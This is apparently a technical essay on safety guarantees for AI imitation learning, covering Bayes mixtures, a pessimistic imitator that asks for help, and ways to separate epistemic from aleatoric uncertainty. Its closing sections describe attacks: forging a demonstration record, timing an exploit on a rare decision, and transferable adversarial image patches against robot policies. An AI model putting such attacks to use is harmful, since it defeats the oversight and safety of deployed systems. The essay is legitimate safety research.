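The other claim concerns a frozen network that adapts to its input, and here there is a short proof that training pushes it toward a Bayes mixture. Suppose each training sequence comes from one task in a family. A task could be a coin with a particular bias or a particular demonstrator. Let π(h) be the share of sequences that come from task h, and P<sub>h</sub>(x) the probability that task h produces sequence x. Nothing labels the sequences by task, so the network trains on data with the distribution

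M(x) = Σ<sub>h</sub> π(h) · P<sub>h</sub>(x).

This is a Bayes mixture with prior weights π(h). Let q(x) be the probability the network gives to the whole sequence, which is the product of its next-token probabilities. Its expected log loss is

Σ<sub>x</sub> M(x) · (−ln q(x)) = Σ<sub>x</sub> M(x) · (−ln M(x)) + KL(M ‖ q).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network. The second is never negative and is zero only when q = M, so the mixture itself has the lowest possible log loss. Its next-token predictions are ratios of the probabilities it assigns to sequences, which is the same as updating a posterior on the sequence so far and averaging the components' predictions under it.

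Suppose a developer trains a network on sequences of coin tosses, drawing each sequence's probability of heads uniformly between 0 and 1. The best prediction after k heads in n tosses is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so after three heads in a row the network should give heads a probability of 0.8. If the training probabilities are instead uniform between 0.45 and 0.55, the best prediction after three heads is 0.505. Even after a thousand heads it can't exceed 0.55, so on a two-headed coin the network would incur a log loss of at least 0.59 nats per toss forever. The network's prior is its training distribution, and any task outside the training family violates realizability.

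If the match were exact, the logarithmic bound would apply to the network, with π(h) in place of w(truth). A demonstrator who accounted for one training document in a million would have w(truth) = 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the network's expected extra loss in predicting that person's text would total at most 13.8 nats per document. Here w(truth) is the demonstrator's share of the training documents, a concrete meaning that it lacked for a network's weights. But real training leaves some gap, and the gap can be large on a rare demonstrator even when the average gap is small, as with the networks that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on random programs.

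### How close do trained networks get?

In *Meta-Trained Agents Implement Bayes-Optimal Agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained recurrent networks across families of prediction and bandit tasks and compared them with the exact Bayesian solutions. The networks behaved much like those solutions. Their internal states were also similar, in that each system could approximately simulate the other.

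Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, made a more detailed comparison of small transformers with the exact mixture for each one's training family, computed numerically. In the simplest test, they trained one network on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins of every bias, then tested both on the same sequences from coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 tosses, the network with the narrower training had a total loss 2.293 bits lower, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the two exact mixtures.

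Harder tests used tokens that each stand for a pair of hidden values. Each value follows its own random rule, in which the next value depends only on the current one. In one version, the table matching tokens to pairs changes with every sequence, so the network has to infer it from context. In another, the network trains with one fixed table, and the test scrambles the token labels. The scrambled data come from outside the training family, and no amount of context lets the exact mixture recover.

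| Extra loss per token, after 1,024 tokens | Exact mixture | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden pairing, eight layers | 0.038 bits | 0.040 bits |
| Hidden pairing, two layers | 0.038 bits | 0.134 to 0.143 bits |
| Scrambled labels, two layers | 2.299 bits | 2.309 bits |

The two-layer networks did no better on the hidden pairing than a mixture that ignores the pairs, which loses 0.124 bits. Using eight layers and more training removed almost all of that loss. Whether a network approximates the Bayes mixture over the family that generated its data therefore depends on its size and training, and a small network can learn a simpler family instead.

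On the scrambled labels, the transformer reproduced the mixture's failure. Feder and Urbanke also changed the rules partway through a sequence without signaling the change. Their calculation for the exact mixture implies that changing the rules for both halves of the pair should add exactly twice as much loss as changing one. The predicted extra loss was 0.345 bits per token, and the transformer's was 0.350, still present 768 tokens after the change. Any predictor that handles the two halves separately and symmetrically would show the doubling, so this result is more evidence of that structure than of Bayesian updating.

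Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that matching losses don't show how the network produces its predictions. Their tests also used at most 64 symbols and 26 million parameters. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) adds that the true posterior is unknown for natural language, so nobody can tell whether a network is doing Bayesian computation or using learned rules of thumb. It argues for using tasks with a known posterior and too many cases to memorise.

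### Is the prior really the training distribution?

The proof assumes a fresh task for every sequence, but in practice the training set is finite. Raventós, Paul and colleagues studied the effect of this in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023). They trained transformers only on a fixed pool of randomly drawn tasks, each a linear rule for predicting a noisy number from a list of inputs.

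With a small pool, the transformers behaved like a Bayes mixture over the rules in the pool, as the proof implies. Above a certain pool size, they made the predictions that would be optimal if every rule in the wider distribution were possible. They did well on new rules, although a mixture over the pool would have had a lower training loss. This is partly good news for imitation, since an imitator may give some weight to demonstrators who never appeared in training. But a designer can't calculate w(truth) from the training data, because the data alone don't determine how the network's effective prior has broadened.

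*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation by modelling a transformer as a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors, one that memorises the training tasks and one that has the wider distribution as its prior. Each predictor's weight depends on its complexity and how well it explains the training data, and changes during training. This model predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. It also connects the two claims, since training acts like a posterior update over strategies while each strategy averages over tasks in context. But the weights come from fitting the model to the network's behaviour, so they describe that behaviour without placing a bound on it.

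### What attention computes

A transformer could carry out this averaging fairly simply. For coins, the posterior depends on the sequence only through the number of heads and tails. In Feder and Urbanke's description, attention, which combines information from earlier positions, collects these counts, and the layers after it convert them into a forecast. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, construct transformers that approximate the Bayesian forecast for Gaussian process regression, a flexible way of fitting curves. Their network runs gradient descent inside its layers to find the mean and variance of the forecast, and they bound the error in terms of the number of attention layers and the precision of the output. The construction proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them.

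In *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, Chedid (2026) analyzes a single attention step, which outputs a weighted average of the values stored at earlier positions, with weights that sum to one. Under particular assumptions, including a Gaussian model of how the network's internal vectors arise, each weight is the posterior probability that its position is the relevant source, and the output is a posterior mean.

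Even then, a network may not predict the next token well. If two equally likely sources have the values +1 and −1, the posterior mean is 0, the same as for a source that is certainly 0, although the two situations may call for different predictions. Chedid splits the extra log loss into the information lost in the network's representation and the error of the final layer, which turns that representation into probabilities. A guarantee would have to limit both, and he leaves open when trained models meet the conditions.

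### Do language models pass a Bayesian test?

Nobody knows the exact mixture for a language model's training text, so researchers have to test for a property that every suitable mixture shares. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested for one such property, the *martingale property*, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Suppose the order of observations carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin. If a Bayesian imagines the next few tosses from their own predictions, updates on them and predicts again, the new prediction must on average equal the original, because imagined data contain no new information.

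In the three-hypothesis example, the mixture predicts A with probability 0.80 after two A's. If it samples an A next, its prediction rises to 0.84, and if it samples a B, the prediction falls to 0.63. The average is 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.63, which is 0.80 apart from rounding. A predictor that fails this test can't be a mixture of hypotheses in which the observations are independent.

Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 tosses of a simulated coin, had them generate either 25 or 100 more, and compared the drift in the generated tosses with that of a Bayesian model with a uniform prior. The language models, released between 2020 and 2023, were Llama-2, Mistral and several versions of GPT from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Over 25 tosses, most models stayed within the expected range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more frequent over 100 tosses. With bell-curve data in place of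 coins, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a simple clinical task written in words. As Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 saw more coin tosses, their uncertainty shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule requires.

Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that language models learn from their input in a Bayesian way. The results are weaker evidence against approximately Bayesian behaviour, for a reason they partly anticipate. A model that departs from the right update with probability 1% at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once within 100 steps, so a long continuation can fail even when each individual prediction is good. They kept their sequences short for this reason.

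A perfect mixture over all of a language model's training text could also fail the test. That text includes people inventing coin tosses, lists that change partway through and examples that end abruptly, so the mixture wouldn't treat the order of tosses as irrelevant. Failing the test therefore rules out only a mixture over fixed coins. Feder and Urbanke likewise expect the match with Bayes to break down when the training data aren't fresh draws from a stable family.

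The drift still matters for imitation, because an imitator that acts alone conditions on its own output, as the models did here. The finite total bound requires the predictor to stay coherent over a whole sequence, and the violations grew as sequences got longer. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse in the coin experiments than the largest GPT-3. If so, the base model is again the better candidate for a guarantee.

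## Can a network's uncertainty replace disagreement among hypotheses?

The pessimistic imitator requests help when the hypotheses in its top set disagree. A network outputs only one distribution over actions, which mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. If the demonstrator chooses between two actions at random, the uncertainty is aleatoric and the imitator should do the same, but if the demonstrator would certainly take one of them and the imitator can't determine which, the uncertainty is epistemic and the imitator should request help.

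### Splitting the entropy

The *entropy* of a distribution, H(p) = −Σ p ln p, is the expected log loss of a predictor that has exactly the right probabilities. For an imitator with several hypotheses, let p be the prediction of one hypothesis drawn according to the posterior weights, and let p̄ be the mixture's prediction. The standard split is

H(p̄) = E[H(p)] + ( H(p̄) − E[H(p)] ).

The left side is the total uncertainty. E[H(p)] is the aleatoric part, the randomness that would remain on average if we knew the correct hypothesis. The bracket is the epistemic part, which equals the *mutual information* between the next action and the correct hypothesis, or how much we would learn, on average, about one by observing the other. It also equals the average KL divergence from the hypotheses to the mixture, so it is zero only if all the hypotheses agree.

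For the three-hypothesis imitator, the split in nats (rounded) is as follows, next to the pessimistic imitator's chance of asking with α = 0.05.

| Demonstrator's actions so far | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Chance of asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| A, A | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| Six A's | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0 |

The last two columns both fall here, but they don't always move together, because mutual information is an average and the pessimistic imitator responds to extremes. Suppose a hypothesis with weight 0.999 is certain of A and another with weight 0.001 is certain of B. The mutual information is 0.008 nats, less than the 0.014 after six A's. With α = 10<sup>−4</sup>, the pessimistic imitator would ask every time in this case but only 40% of the time after six A's (the lower α readmits the 0.5 hypothesis), and no cutoff on mutual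 information can reproduce that ordering.

### One answer per context

Ordinary training doesn't give a network the information it needs to separate chance from ignorance. Suppose a network trains on a large pile of coins, each tossed once. Either every coin is fair, or half the coins always land heads and the other half always land tails, with nothing visible to show which kind a coin is. Single tosses have the same distribution in both cases, so no number of them could tell the cases apart. The best prediction is 0.5 in both, with a log loss of 0.69. Tossing each coin twice would distinguish them, because the two tosses would agree half the time if the coins were fair and always if they were not.

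Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. A model estimates a 50% chance that an X-ray shows a bone needing a cast. The scan itself may be ambiguous, or the model may be unable to tell clear positives from clear negatives. In both cases the prediction can be *calibrated*, meaning that half of all scans with a 50% prediction do show a bone needing a cast. A second doctor's independent opinion on each scan would show which case it is.

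Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, point to a general result that it is impossible to tell how close a model is to the true probabilities from one answer per question, without assumptions about the process that generated the answers. Language models mostly see only one answer per context, because long contexts rarely recur in their training text. The exception is a text that contains several tosses of the same coin, which is why the networks in the coin experiments could learn to update as they read.

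### What the methods for ordinary data assume

A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately on the same data, usually from different random starting weights. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the spread is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The networks should agree on inputs similar to the training data but can differ elsewhere. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) tested this on a problem with two options and data about only one of them. The ensemble's estimated uncertainty was about ten times larger for the option without data.

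But networks that share an architecture and a loss function can also make the same mistake. Suppose a demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, and each network learns an average steering angle by minimising squared error. The networks will all agree on steering straight at the obstacle.

With more data, the members of an ensemble can come to agree while still being wrong. Johnson and colleagues simulated yes-or-no answers whose true probability varied with the input both gradually and rapidly. Given many samples, the ensemble members converged on the same predictions, although they had missed part of the pattern. Increasing network size might have a similar effect. If a very wide network behaved like an average of 100 independent smaller ones, the standard deviation of predictions across such wide networks would be a tenth of that across the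 small ones, while any error common to all the small ones would remain. The ensembles in the experiments described here are too small to test whether wide language models behave this way.

Bayesian methods instead try to represent the posterior over a network's weights. Sampling is the most direct way, but Izmailov and colleagues needed the equivalent of 60 million passes through the data to do it well. The *Laplace approximation* takes much less computation. It fits a bell curve around the trained weights, narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat.

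For example, the network with a single weight θ gives A the probability p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>). After seven A's in ten actions, the best fit is p = 0.70. The curvature of the loss there is 10 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 2.1, so the standard deviation of θ is 1/√2.1, or 0.69. Values of θ within one standard deviation of the best fit give p between 0.54 and 0.82. After 700 A's in 1,000 actions, that range narrows to between 0.69 and 0.71.

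Now suppose those 1,000 actions came from two kinds of situation that the network can't distinguish, and the demonstrator always chose A in one kind and always B in the other. The range would be just as narrow, but the demonstrator's real probability of A would be 1 or 0 in every situation. The posterior is narrow because the data determine the best value of θ, even though no value of θ is correct for both kinds of situation.

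The ideal mixture has the same problem, so a better approximation to the posterior wouldn't help. With the demonstrator who chooses A 70% of the time, the mutual information goes to zero as the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis that A has probability 0.5. The pessimistic imitator then stops querying the demonstrator but keeps choosing B half the time instead of 30% of the time.

Two other methods get an uncertainty estimate from a single network. An *epistemic neural network* takes an extra random input, the index, and its predictions vary with it. In one design, the *epinet*, a fixed "prior" network changes the prediction depending on the index, and a trained component learns to correct that change. Training can cancel the change where there is data, and the variation that remains is the uncertainty estimate.

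*Evidential* networks output a distribution over probabilities. For a coin, the output might be a bell-shaped curve centred on 0.5, which is narrow if the network is confident that the coin is fair and wide otherwise. But the probability of heads on a single toss depends only on the curve's mean. A flat curve and one concentrated at 0.5 both give heads a probability of 0.5, so they have the same log loss on every single toss, and the width comes from whatever penalty the designer adds to the loss. Pairs of tosses do distinguish the curves, since two tosses of the same coin should agree two thirds of the time under the flat curve and about half the time under the narrow one. Johnson and colleagues cite proofs that many training objectives of this kind do not encourage accurate uncertainty estimates.

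### Estimated and actual error

Testing these methods requires knowing the true probabilities. Johnson and colleagues used a set of small photographs with more than 50 human labels each, so the share of people choosing each label is known fairly accurately. In effect, the demonstrator is the pool of annotators, and the network has to predict the share choosing each label. A harder version added more classes and scrambled the central pixels of the images. The table compares each method's estimate of its own squared error with the actual squared error, summed over the classes and averaged over eight training runs.

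| Method | Estimated | Actual | Estimated, harder task | Actual, harder task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Laplace-type approximation | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction with Laplace-type network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

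The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task but its estimate didn't change, so the estimate fell from about a quarter of the true error to about a tenth. The epinet's estimate rose with the difficulty but was still only about half of the actual error. All four methods that work from single answers were overconfident. The pair method's inventors ran the comparison, and they deliberately tuned every method for the likelihood it gave to the data rather than for the accuracy of its uncertainty estimates. Tuning for that accuracy might have narrowed the differences, but a designer with only single answers couldn't do that.

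In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026) trained five networks to copy demonstrations of a simulated car race. They then let another imitator, the learner, drive. At each step it received a reward of +1 if the ensemble's variance was below the 98th percentile of the variance on the demonstrations, and −1 if it was above. The reward was meant to push the learner back toward situations the demonstrator had covered.

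Some learners drew their actions from a Gaussian distribution and others from a Beta distribution, which produces only valid steering and pedal commands. The Beta learners' variance rarely crossed the threshold in the first 1,000 steps, and it often stayed below it even when the car was scoring badly or had left the track. The Beta learner trained on 20 demonstrations from a driver whose actions were also bounded averaged 794 before this extra training and 267 at the end of it, where a score of 900 counts as solving the task.

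Petrazzini and Antonelo's measure of disagreement may explain part of this. They multiplied the covariance of the ensemble's predictions by the learner's own action on both sides, so halving the action quarters the score, and an action of exactly zero scores zero however much the five networks disagree. The constant reward also can't fully explain the decline, since the Gaussian learners deteriorated by the end of training too. Larger ensembles and wider networks did not prevent it. Disagreement seemed to help for a while. With a single demonstration, the best intermediate version of the learner beat plain copying by 61% or 112%, depending on the demonstrator, but they picked that version using the true race score and ran each setting only once.

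### Two answers to the same question

Johnson and colleagues solve the two-coin problem by collecting the second toss. They train a network on inputs x, each paired with two independent answers. The network predicts the first answer, then predicts the second given the first. If the network already has the right probabilities, seeing the first answer doesn't help it predict the second. If it doesn't, it can use the first answer to improve its second prediction, which they call cheating.

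Let q(y | x) be the probability that the first answer is y, and q(y | y, x) the probability that the second is y when the first was y. The estimated variance is

V = q(y | x) · ( q(y | y, x) − q(y | x) ).

For the fair coin, this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the coin that always lands the same way, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, which is the squared error of predicting 0.5 when the true probability is 0 or 1.

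This works because the network treats some inputs alike, and the true probability p of answer y may vary within such a group. A calibrated network assigns probability E[p] to one answer being y and E[p²] to two answers both being y, where E is the average over the group. So V = E[p²] − E[p]², which is the variance of the true probability around the prediction.

The same two numbers give a safety bound. Let C = q(y | x) / q(y | y, x), which equals E[p]² / E[p²], and let s be the share of the group in which the demonstrator would ever give y. Since p is zero in the rest of the group, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives E[p]² ≤ s · E[p²], and therefore C ≤ s. The chance that the demonstrator would never give y is 1 − s, which is at most 1 − C. For coins that always land the same way, C is 0.5, and half of them never land heads.

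To test this on language, Johnson and colleagues trained a transformer with 19 million parameters to make true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number." Early digits appeared much more often in training than late ones. The share of false statements was generally a little below 1 − C, as the bound predicts. For digit 2,506, which the network had not learned, C was 0.25 for the statement that the digit is six and 0.53 for the statement that it is even. But the network was not perfectly calibrated. C sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible in a calibrated model, and it reached about 10,000 in rare cases involving garbled answers.

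Johnson and colleagues' imitation test is closer to the pessimistic imitator. An agent has to reach a goal across a frozen lake that has an unsafe patch. The demonstrators always know where the patch is and avoid it, but the imitator can see it only half the time. Plain imitation would cross at random when the patch is hidden. They trained on pairs of demonstrations with the same unsafe patch, and discarded any path for which C differed from 1 by more than 0.05. When the patch was visible, the imitator took the same shortcuts as the demonstrators. When it was hidden, the imitator kept only paths that went around the lake.

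### What the pair guarantees need

Above all, these methods need two independent responses to the same context, which are impossible to collect in many settings. A driver meets a particular junction in particular traffic and light only once. A person who continues the same letter twice remembers the first attempt, so the second isn't independent. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which happen once per patient. Pairs are easy to get when the demonstrator is itself a model that can answer repeatedly, or when many people can label the same picture. With many labelers, the imitator learns to copy the crowd rather than any one person, and differences between people count as randomness.

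Most of the theorems also need the pair predictor to be calibrated. For yes-or-no answers, Johnson and colleagues can drop this requirement by using a held-out set of pairs to correct the variance estimates, but the resulting intervals are wide. Their illustration uses a million pairs and treats any variance below 0.0004 as 0.0004. If the variance estimates are accurate, an interval that fails 5% of the time extends √(0.0004/0.05), or about 0.09, either side of the prediction. An interval that wide can't distinguish an action the demonstrator takes one time in a billion from one taken one time in twenty.

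The guarantees also hold only on average over inputs, so they can miss a rare exception. Suppose the network gives the same output in a million equally likely situations, and the demonstrator takes a certain action in all but one, where it would be disastrous. A perfectly calibrated C for that action is 0.999999. The rule from the frozen lake would let the imitator take the action in all million situations, including the disastrous one.

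### More than two answers

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to any number of answers. Their model predicts a mixture of distributions for each input. It is *higher-order calibrated* if that mixture matches the mixture of true distributions in the group of inputs that get the same prediction. For the X-rays, a calibrated model would predict either a single 50% or an even split between 0% and 100%, whichever matches the group. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that, for such a model, the aleatoric part of the entropy split equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over the group, and the epistemic part equals the average KL divergence from the group's true distributions to their mean.

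The method uses *snapshots*, sets of k independent answers to the same input. With yes-or-no answers, pairs are enough for one common measure of uncertainty, but the data requirements grow quickly with the number of possible answers. For the travel agent's 17 actions, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence given about 22,000 pairs per group of inputs. With snapshots of ten answers, the same guarantee would require over 700 million snapshots per group. For a language model with 50,000 tokens, even pairs would require about 170 billion per group. Fewer may be enough in practice.

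On the photographs with many human labels, larger snapshots gave more accurate estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, with a clear gain beyond pairs. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed ordinary objects from odd angles or in close-up, which people recognise easily. The most aleatoric images were mostly blurry or ambiguous and divided the annotators. A designer could resolve the epistemic uncertainty with more training data, and an imitator should ask about the images that cause it.

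### Repeating an answer in the prompt

A language model might supply the second answer itself, if it has learned from its training text how answers to the same question are related. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues proposed a test of this kind in a 2024 paper on iterative prompting, which *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) cites. The tester repeats a candidate answer in the prompt and measures how much the model's probabilities change. If the question is to name a European capital, repeating "Paris" should leave "Rome" a likely answer. If the question has one right answer that the model hasn't learned, repeating an answer should make the model much more likely to give it.

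The inference depends on the model treating the repeated answer as evidence about the question. Language models also tend to continue a repeated phrase because it is repeated, so a large change in the prediction may reflect copying. A small change may mean only that the model updates too little. Some models failed Falck and colleagues' martingale test, which shows that updating within a prompt isn't reliably Bayesian. Johnson and colleagues train their network on pairs of independent answers, so its training penalises both errors. Ordinary training on text penalises them only where the text contains several independent answers to the same question.

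### Is the distinction well defined?

These methods all assume that there is a fact about how much of an imitator's uncertainty is epistemic, and there is a good argument that there isn't. The Bayes mixture is itself a rule for assigning probabilities to sequences, so it could be a hypothesis. An imitator whose only hypothesis is the three-hypothesis mixture makes the same predictions as the original three-hypothesis imitator on every possible sequence. But by the entropy formula it has no epistemic uncertainty at the start, while the original has 0.25 nats. A pessimistic imitator with that single hypothesis would never ask, while the original would begin by asking 80% of the time. Ahdritz and colleagues make the related point that the formula depends only on the prediction, not on the world.

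The boundary also depends on what counts as the same context. On the frozen lake, the two demonstrations in each pair shared the same unsafe patch. If the researchers had moved the patch between them, the first path would have given no information about the second. C would have been 1 for every path, and the imitator would have treated the hidden danger as randomness in the demonstrator's behavior and crossed the lake.

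One reply is to define epistemic uncertainty by what further answers would reveal. After one A, the prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.71 whether the imitator stores three hypotheses or one mixture, so a test based on second answers gives the same result for both. Ahdritz and colleagues reply that calibration connects the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to the world. They prove that a model is higher-order calibrated exactly when its estimates of aleatoric uncertainty are right on average for every concave measure of uncertainty, including entropy.

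These replies seem to me to answer the first objection but only weaken the second. Someone still has to decide what to hold fixed between the two answers. For imitation, a natural choice is everything the demonstrator would take into account, but then whoever collects the data has to recreate details that the imitator can't see.

### A set that contains the truth

Even a perfect disagreement score would not give an imitator the pessimistic guarantee. Cohen and colleagues sum up their rule as "Don't do anything I might never do", where "might" means that at least one hypothesis in the top set implies the demonstrator would never do it. The guarantee comes from that set containing the correct hypothesis, and disagreement determines only how often the imitator asks for help.

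A disagreement score depends only on the hypotheses in the set and their weights, so it is the same whether or not any of them is right. After two A's, the three-hypothesis imitator plays A half the time. If the 0.5 hypothesis is correct, the imitator gives neither action more probability than the demonstrator does. If the demonstrator has instead switched permanently to B, the score is the same, but the imitator plays A half the time when the demonstrator never would.

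Held-out demonstrations can show that a set of hypotheses is missing something. For example, if a demonstrator chooses A 70% of the time, held-out data will soon reveal the error in a set that has converged on a probability of 0.5. Rare actions are much harder to check. If an imitator makes no disastrous choices in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such choices is about 3/n, so lowering the limit to one in a billion takes about three billion trials without one. The limit applies only to situations drawn from the same distribution as the trials.

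## What happens when an adversary chooses the inputs?

An adversary can look for the situation where an imitator does worst, so a guarantee about average performance offers little protection. The Bayes mixture's guarantee is stronger because it holds for every sequence, including those an adversary chooses. The mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis with prior weight w by at most ln(1/w). For example, the three-hypothesis mixture loses 694.2 nats over 1,000 actions on the sequence B, A, B, A, ..., which always contradicts it. The 0.5 hypothesis loses 693.1 nats and the other two lose about 1,204 each, so the mixture's regret against the best of the three is ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

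### Hostile situations, genuine answers

An attacker usually controls the situations the imitator faces but not how the demonstrator responds to them. Someone might put misleading signs along a road, but the demonstrator would still drive as usual. Each hypothesis gives a probability to each action in each situation, so the mixture's probability for a list of actions is still a weighted sum, and dominance still holds. If the demonstrator follows a hypothesis of weight w, the KL divergences from demonstrator to mixture add up to at most ln(1/w) in expectation, even if the attacker picks each situation after seeing all the earlier predictions.

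Theorem 1, which limits the pessimistic imitator's queries, also holds in any environment, so an attacker can't make the imitator keep querying at a constant rate forever. Cohen and colleagues call the lack of assumptions about the environment mundane, because an imitator has to predict only the demonstrator. But Theorems 4 and 5 assume fairness, which a real attacker can violate. For example, if a thief strikes only when the human driver is away from the wheel, events will turn out differently no matter how good the copy is.

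The correct hypothesis also has to be right about the demonstrator in every situation the attacker can create, including ones no one has seen. The recorded answers must also come from the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator never chooses B, and an attacker inserts one forged B into the record. The correct hypothesis gave B probability zero, so Bayes' rule permanently eliminates that hypothesis. The inequality still holds, but it no longer limits the imitator's loss, because the correct hypothesis now has infinite loss.

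### The whole budget on one action

The total loss is at most ln(1/w), but a single action can account for all of it. At any point, the mixture can lose at most a further ln(1/p) relative to the correct hypothesis, where p is that hypothesis's current posterior weight. Demonstrations lower this limit only when they are evidence against the wrong hypotheses.

In Christiano's example with a million hypotheses, most of the 13.8 nats could fall on one dangerous decision. If the hypotheses agree in every ordinary situation, even a billion ordinary demonstrations leave p at one in a million. An attacker can then wait until a mistake would do the most damage and create the one rare situation in which only the correct hypothesis predicts the right action. If the demonstrator supplies the right action afterwards, p jumps to 1 and the same attack can't work again, but a mixture acting alone gets no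 such correction.

Hutter and Muchnik (2004), in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, bound the number of such steps. They measure the gap between the two predictions by the *Hellinger distance*, the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. As with KL divergence, the expected number of steps with a distance of at least ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε. They also prove that the probability of (ln(1/w) + c)/ε or more such steps is at most e<sup>−c/2</sup>.

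If w is one in a million and ε = 0.5, the expected number of steps with a distance of 0.5 or more is at most 27.6, and the chance of 68 or more such steps is below one in 20,000. When the demonstrator is certain of an action, a distance that large means the mixture gives that action a probability of about 56% or less. So the attacker gets few successes, but the theorem doesn't limit when they occur.

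If α were below one in a million, the pessimistic imitator would avoid failure in the rare situation. The correct hypothesis would be in the top set, and its disagreement with the others would make the imitator ask for help.

### Random sequences on which convergence fails

If the demonstrator follows a hypothesis in the class, the mixture's predictions converge to the demonstrator's with probability one. Convergence can still fail on sequences whose total probability is zero, and Hutter and Muchnik found such a sequence for Solomonoff's predictor. The sequence is *Martin-Löf random* for a fair coin, meaning that it passes every computable test of randomness, but they prove that at least one version of the predictor never settles at 0.5 on it. *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) extends the result to every universal mixture, whatever its prior.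 *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, an MSc thesis by Saarinen (2025), extends both arguments from the fair coin to other computable sources that satisfy a boundedness condition.

The every-sequence guarantee still holds on the bad sequence, so the predictor's total log loss never exceeds the coin's by more than ln(1/w). The loss also never falls more than a constant below the coin's, because the sequence is Martin-Löf random, which can be defined by this property. The predictor's errors must therefore cancel, so it keeps assigning the actual symbol a probability above 0.5 at some steps and below 0.5 at others, forever.

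I don't think this limit matters much for safety. A demonstrator who really tosses a coin produces such a sequence with probability zero, and an attacker couldn't compute the one in the proof, because it depends on the exact values of an incomputable predictor. Hutter and Muchnik also show that a mixture over computable probability distributions alone converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, though that mixture is also incomputable. Solomonoff's predictor differs from it by including "defective" distributions, whose probabilities can add up to less than one.

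### Situations that training never covered

A frozen network's loss is averaged over its training contexts, so it can be low even when the network makes huge errors in rare ones, as was the case for the networks trained on random programs. The average doesn't limit the error in contexts that never occurred in training.

A network with frozen weights can respond to an error only if the error appears in its input, and the input is cleared when a new conversation or drive begins. An attacker who finds a context that causes an error can therefore use it repeatedly against every copy of the network.

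Trained networks can fail in unfamiliar contexts even without an attacker. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Success rates were as high as 95% on LIBERO, a standard set of manipulation tasks, but fell below 30% after modest changes to factors such as the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position. Changing the instructions barely affected the policies, and further experiments suggested that they tended to ignore the instructions completely.

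Newer policies do better. In October 2026, *RoboSeed* reported 96.75% success on LIBERO for one policy and 80.03% across the 10,030 altered versions, with no extra training on them. Success was about 95% with changed lighting and 94% with changed background textures, but 65.67% with new camera viewpoints and 60.77% with new starting positions. The categories differ in difficulty, so these figures don't establish which kind of change is hardest in general. Even so, a policy can improve greatly on average and still do much worse in some kinds of situation than in others.

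### Attacks on robot policies

In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked five behavioural-cloning algorithms in three simulated tasks (lifting a cube, and two called Can and Square). They added one small, fixed pattern to every camera image and left the robot's other sensor readings unchanged. They computed the pattern in advance, so the attack needed no calculation while the robot was moving.

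Attacks that used the policy's weights reduced average task success by at least 65% for every task and algorithm. Patterns computed against one algorithm also worked on others, reducing success by up to 88% on the cube, 99% on Can and 100% on Square. The algorithms ranged from ones that predict a single movement to ones that predict a full distribution over movements. The more elaborate ones were somewhat more resilient, but all remained highly vulnerable.

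The transfer between algorithms is a problem for an imitator that relies on disagreement within an ensemble, because a single pattern can make several networks fail together. The networks might still produce different wrong movements, but the experiment didn't test whether their disagreement would reveal the attack.

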